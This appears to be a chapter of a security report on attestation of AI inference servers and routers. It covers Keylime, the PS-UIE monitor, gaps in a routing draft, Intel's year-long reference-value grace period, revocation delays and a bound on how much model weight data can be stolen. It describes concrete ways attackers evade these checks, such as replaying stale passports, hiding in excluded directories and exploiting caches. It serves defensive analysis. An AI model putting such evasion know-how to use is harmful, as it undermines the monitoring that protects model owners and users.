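Runtime attestation continues measurement after start-up. Linux can hash each program as it starts and extend the hash into a TPM register, and Keylime, an open-source system, regularly collects the resulting log and quote. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime took under a second to detect a script that was not on the approved list. The measurements did not noticeably slow down a compilation of the Linux kernel, which opens many files and runs many programs. But Keylime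 detects a program after it has started, and in one second a thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could send out 1.25 gigabytes of weights, or the 32-byte key that decrypts all of them.

A later study of Keylime, cited by Sasaki and colleagues, found that unexpected operating system updates made healthy machines fail attestation. It also found five weaknesses that let attackers avoid detection. Wang, who studied Keylime at the University of Illinois, told Linux developers that the log may not show everything that ran. Operators can exclude directories and whole file systems from the checks, and attackers could hide in any of them.

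Mao and Chang (2026), in *PS-UIE*, built a system that blocks unapproved programs instead of reporting them afterwards. It runs inside an AMD SEV-SNP virtual machine:

1. When Linux is about to make a file's code executable, it pauses and asks a monitor. The monitor runs in the same virtual machine at a higher privilege level, so the operating system cannot alter it.
2. The monitor hashes the code and looks for the hash in a signed policy.
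3. Linux runs the code only if the monitor allows it.
4. The monitor logs the decision and extends the log entry's hash into a virtual TPM register. A verifier can then request a quote with a new nonce and check the log against it.

With the policy enforced, a 4-kilobyte program took 1.11 times as long to start as without the system, and a 1-megabyte program took 9.19 times as long. Loading 16 shared libraries took about 2.6 times as long. A quick filter reduced that to 1.3 times, but it can only reject code that is missing from the policy, so it doesn't speed up the loading of approved libraries. These delays would matter little for an inference server that starts its programs once and runs them for weeks.

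The protection has gaps that matter for AI services. Mao and Chang assume that the Linux kernel reports every request faithfully, so an attacker who controls the kernel could run code without the monitor checking it. The system checks compiled programs and libraries, but an approved Python interpreter reads scripts as data, so a modified script would apparently pass. An attacker who exploits a bug to reuse code already in memory would also trigger no check. The system refuses executable memory not backed by a file, which stops much injected code but also breaks programs that compile code as they run.

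Routers have had less attention. Trusted Path Routing can detect some changes after a router joins the network, because neighbours request a new quote at every re-authentication and the verifier can subscribe to changes in the registers. It cannot detect a change that never reaches a register. Krontiris, Giannetsos and Birkholz (2025) go too far in *Extending Trusted Path Routed* when they argue that it has no mechanism to detect or respond to changes after a router joins. They suggest that routers track their own state and notify the verifier when it changes, but they have not built such a system, and they leave open how a verifier should weigh reports from sources of unequal reliability.

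### Can a changed router keep its grade?

Even when a register does change, the routing draft by Birkholz and colleagues gives conflicting instructions. A router's neighbour receives a stamped passport, which combines the verifier's earlier package with a new TPM quote. For current TPMs, three of the neighbour's steps matter here:

- **Step 5.3** requires "the hash" in the new quote to match the verifier's package.
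- **Step 5.5** leaves the router ungraded if step 5.3 fails.
- **Step 5.6** accepts the old grade if the register values and restart counters are unchanged. It also accepts the grade if only the counters are unchanged, provided that the TPM's clock has not advanced by "an unacceptable number of seconds".

Let D mean that the register values match, C that the counters match, and T that little time has passed. Step 5.6 then accepts the router if

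C ∧ (D ∨ T).

By itself, this lets a router with changed measurements keep its grade for a while. Suppose the verifier grades router C at noon, someone loads an unapproved program on it at 12:01, and its neighbour accepts grades up to five minutes old. When the two routers re-authenticate at 12:04, the new quote shows the change, but the neighbour still accepts the grade. It would reject the grade at 12:06. If someone changed the start-up software instead, the neighbour would reject the grade sooner, because the router has to restart to load the new software and the counters would no longer match.

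Whether a changed router reaches step 5.6 depends on what "the hash" in step 5.3 means. If it means the hash of the register values, the changed router fails at step 5.3, so D is always true by step 5.6, the condition reduces to C, and the time limit has no effect. If it means a hash of the verifier's package, the changed router passes step 5.3 and the time limit protects its grade.

The wording seems to come from the grading draft by Voit and colleagues, where the same step concerns a hash of the attestation result. But the quote in the routing draft contains no such hash, and the only hash described there covers the register values. The interpretation in which the changed router is rejected therefore fits the text better and is safer. Under that interpretation, however, one rule can never affect the outcome, so the draft is inconsistent either way. The rule may have been intended to keep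 links up while the verifier grades a legitimate update.

A more serious problem arises when the registers stay the same, because step 5.6 then sets no time limit. Suppose an attacker exploits a newly published firmware flaw to take over router B while it is running. The verifier lowers B's hardware grade to a warning and sends B a new package. The attacker can discard this package and keep presenting the old one. The old package's signature is still valid, the registers haven't changed and B hasn't restarted, so its neighbours continue to accept the affirming grade. The package contains the time of the appraisal, but the steps don't require the neighbour to check it.

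Voit and colleagues' draft uses time in the opposite way, removing the grade when the time gap between the two sets of evidence is large or uncertain. A revised routing draft could require all three conditions, C ∧ D ∧ T, which would reject both the changed router and the old package.

### Reference values up to a year old

A policy that accepts only up-to-date processors depends on the chip maker's definition of "up to date". Intel publishes signed data that lists the security versions of its firmware. After a fix, it publishes new data that marks unpatched machines as out of date, but the older data remains valid for some time.

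*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) reports that this time has grown. Valid versions of the data used to be at most six weeks apart, but Intel kept the old data valid for up to six months after the fixes of March 2024, and for twelve months after those of November 2024. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells attestation software and has an interest in the problem, but Intel's own announcement, *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* (Scott_R_Intel), also describes a 12-month period between the "early" and "standard" data. Because "standard" is the default, a verifier that keeps it may rate an unpatched TDX server as up to date for a year after the flaw becomes public.

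At first, asking for the early data was not enough. The old and new data both had valid signatures, and Beekman explains that a verifier relying only on the signatures could not tell the versions apart. A cloud provider could therefore supply the old data and delay its own updates unnoticed. Fortanix raised this with Intel in September 2024. In April 2025, Intel began publishing signed version numbers, so a verifier can now insist on a recent version.

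Intel explains the delay by saying that, under its earlier attestation service, marking machines as out of date immediately could have cut off many of them before their owners could update. Early data can also be wrong. Scott_R_Intel reports in *Trusted Computing Base Recovery 19 Update* that the early data required a processor update delivered through the BIOS when one loaded by the operating system should have been enough. Servers with adequate protection could therefore have failed a strict policy.

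A relying party can set its own grace period. Intel documents that its Trust Authority service reports both the status and the date of a machine's security level, so a policy might allow 30 days instead of a year. Even 30 days is generous for a model owner with 50 listed servers, who can ask the provider to patch all 50 and then switch to the early data.

AMD's FABRICKED flaw involved a different delay, between the fix and the AMD bulletin that gave the minimum version numbers. A verifier that waited for the bulletin to learn those numbers would have accepted unpatched machines for four or five months after a fix existed.

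### Revoked keys

When a chip maker learns that someone has stolen an attestation key, it can revoke the key's certificate, but verifiers then have to learn of the revocation. NVIDIA's *API Documentation* describes a service that reports the status of device certificates in real time. The request can include a nonce, but the sample command omits it and also skips verification of the reply. This is harmless in a manual test, but a verifier built around the same command would accept an old or forged reply showing that the certificate was still good.

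Verifiers may also store the replies. NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* documents a cache whose lifetime the developer chooses. With a one-hour lifetime, a verifier that checked just before a revocation would accept the stolen key for almost another hour. NVIDIA can also put a certificate on hold, and its *GPU Claims* shows that this produces a warning. A key service for model weights should withhold the decryption key when it receives that warning, because it can release the key later if NVIDIA lifts the hold.

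Chip makers do not appear to publish how long they take to revoke a key after someone reports it stolen. Sakurai notes that revocation may take time, which is why TEE Anchor has its own revocation lists. Checking a list added less than a millisecond in tests. The lists help only after somebody discovers the theft, and a careful thief will avoid raising suspicion.

### A bound on exposure

These delays add up. Let

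- R be the delay before a verifier acts on a revocation or new reference values,
- M the longest interval between measurements,
- L the lifetime of an attestation result, and
- S the time needed to reroute traffic or close open sessions.

Suppose a chip maker revokes a server's key at noon. The verifier may not know until R later. It may then rely on stored evidence for up to M before it appraises the server again, and issue a last favourable result just before that appraisal. A relying party can use this result for another L, and a session opened at the last moment takes S to close. So

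exposure ≤ R + M + L + S.

If the attacker changes a program that the measurements cover, the verifier doesn't need information from the chip maker, and R is zero. If the measurements don't reflect the change and nobody discovers it, the exposure has no bound.

A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits, which takes 800 seconds to send at 10 gigabits per second. A result that is valid for 24 hours (86,400 seconds) leaves a compromised server enough time to send 108 copies. The table adds illustrative values for the other delays.

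| Policy | R | M | L | S | Total | Full copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-long results | 1 hour | 10 min | 24 hours | 5 min | 25 h 15 min | 113 |
| Five-minute results | 1 hour | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 80 min | 6 |
| Five-minute results, faster revocation | 1 min | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | 21 min | 1 |
| Five-minute results, Intel's default data | 12 months | 10 min | 5 min | 5 min | about a year | about 39,000 |

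Shortening one delay helps only until another makes up most of the total. The last policy renews its results every five minutes but may still trust a server with a known flaw for a year. The thief needs only one copy, so the total delay would have to be below 800 seconds (13 minutes and 20 seconds) to interrupt the first copy.

### What a relying party can still take back

The longer a compromised server keeps receiving prompts, the more of them are exposed. At 100 prompts per second, it receives 126,000 in 21 minutes and 480,000 in 80 minutes. Closing the sessions protects all later prompts but not the ones the server already has. Similarly, rerouting traffic around a compromised router protects only later packets.

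Once a key service has sent the data key to a compromised machine, lowering the machine's grade a second later does not protect the model. The owner can encrypt the next model with a new key, but the attacker can still decrypt every copy of the current one. Keeping the period of outdated evidence short also offers little protection, because the attacker can choose to request the key during that period. Before each release, the key service should therefore require evidence with a new nonce, use the newest reference values and check revocation without a cache.

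These checks don't cover a server that was healthy when it received the key and compromised later. Its weights leave at a limited speed, however, so quick detection can still save most of them:

data lost ≤ outgoing speed × exposure.

If the owner limits the server's outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, a thief can take about 16 gigabytes in 21 minutes, less than 2 per cent of a terabyte. The limit works only if the thief cannot both extract the data key and find an encrypted copy elsewhere.

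### Short lifetimes and verifier outages

Short-lived attestation results make a service depend on its verifier staying available. If servers renew five-minute results every minute, the first results expire four minutes after the verifier fails, so a half-hour outage would block users for up to 26 minutes. If they renewed day-long results every hour, the same outage would not block anyone. Frequent renewal also increases the verifier's workload. With 10,000 servers, it performs about 167 appraisals per second if each server renews every minute, compared with about three if each renews hourly.

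If an operator accepts expired results during a verifier outage, an attacker who has compromised a server can disable the verifier to keep the server's old grade in use. Refusing expired results limits the attacker to causing an outage, and a second verifier makes that harder.

The right lifetime for a stored result depends on what the relying party is about to do. A key service can manage without stored results, because a new server can usually wait for the verifier to recover. A chat service needs them to answer quickly, but it can expire them after a few minutes if it runs several verifiers. A grade several hours old may be acceptable for routers that carry only encrypted packets.

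Operators can also keep the verifier's data closer to their own machines. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes an on-premises product that stores reference values and revocation data, including for systems with no outside connection. On such a system, a revocation takes effect only after the operator brings in new data. Intel's Trust Authority can check GPU evidence with a local verifier, which removes one call to NVIDIA's service. The local verifier still gets its reference values and revocation status from NVIDIA, so in a long outage the operator eventually has to refuse the GPUs or rely on old data about them.
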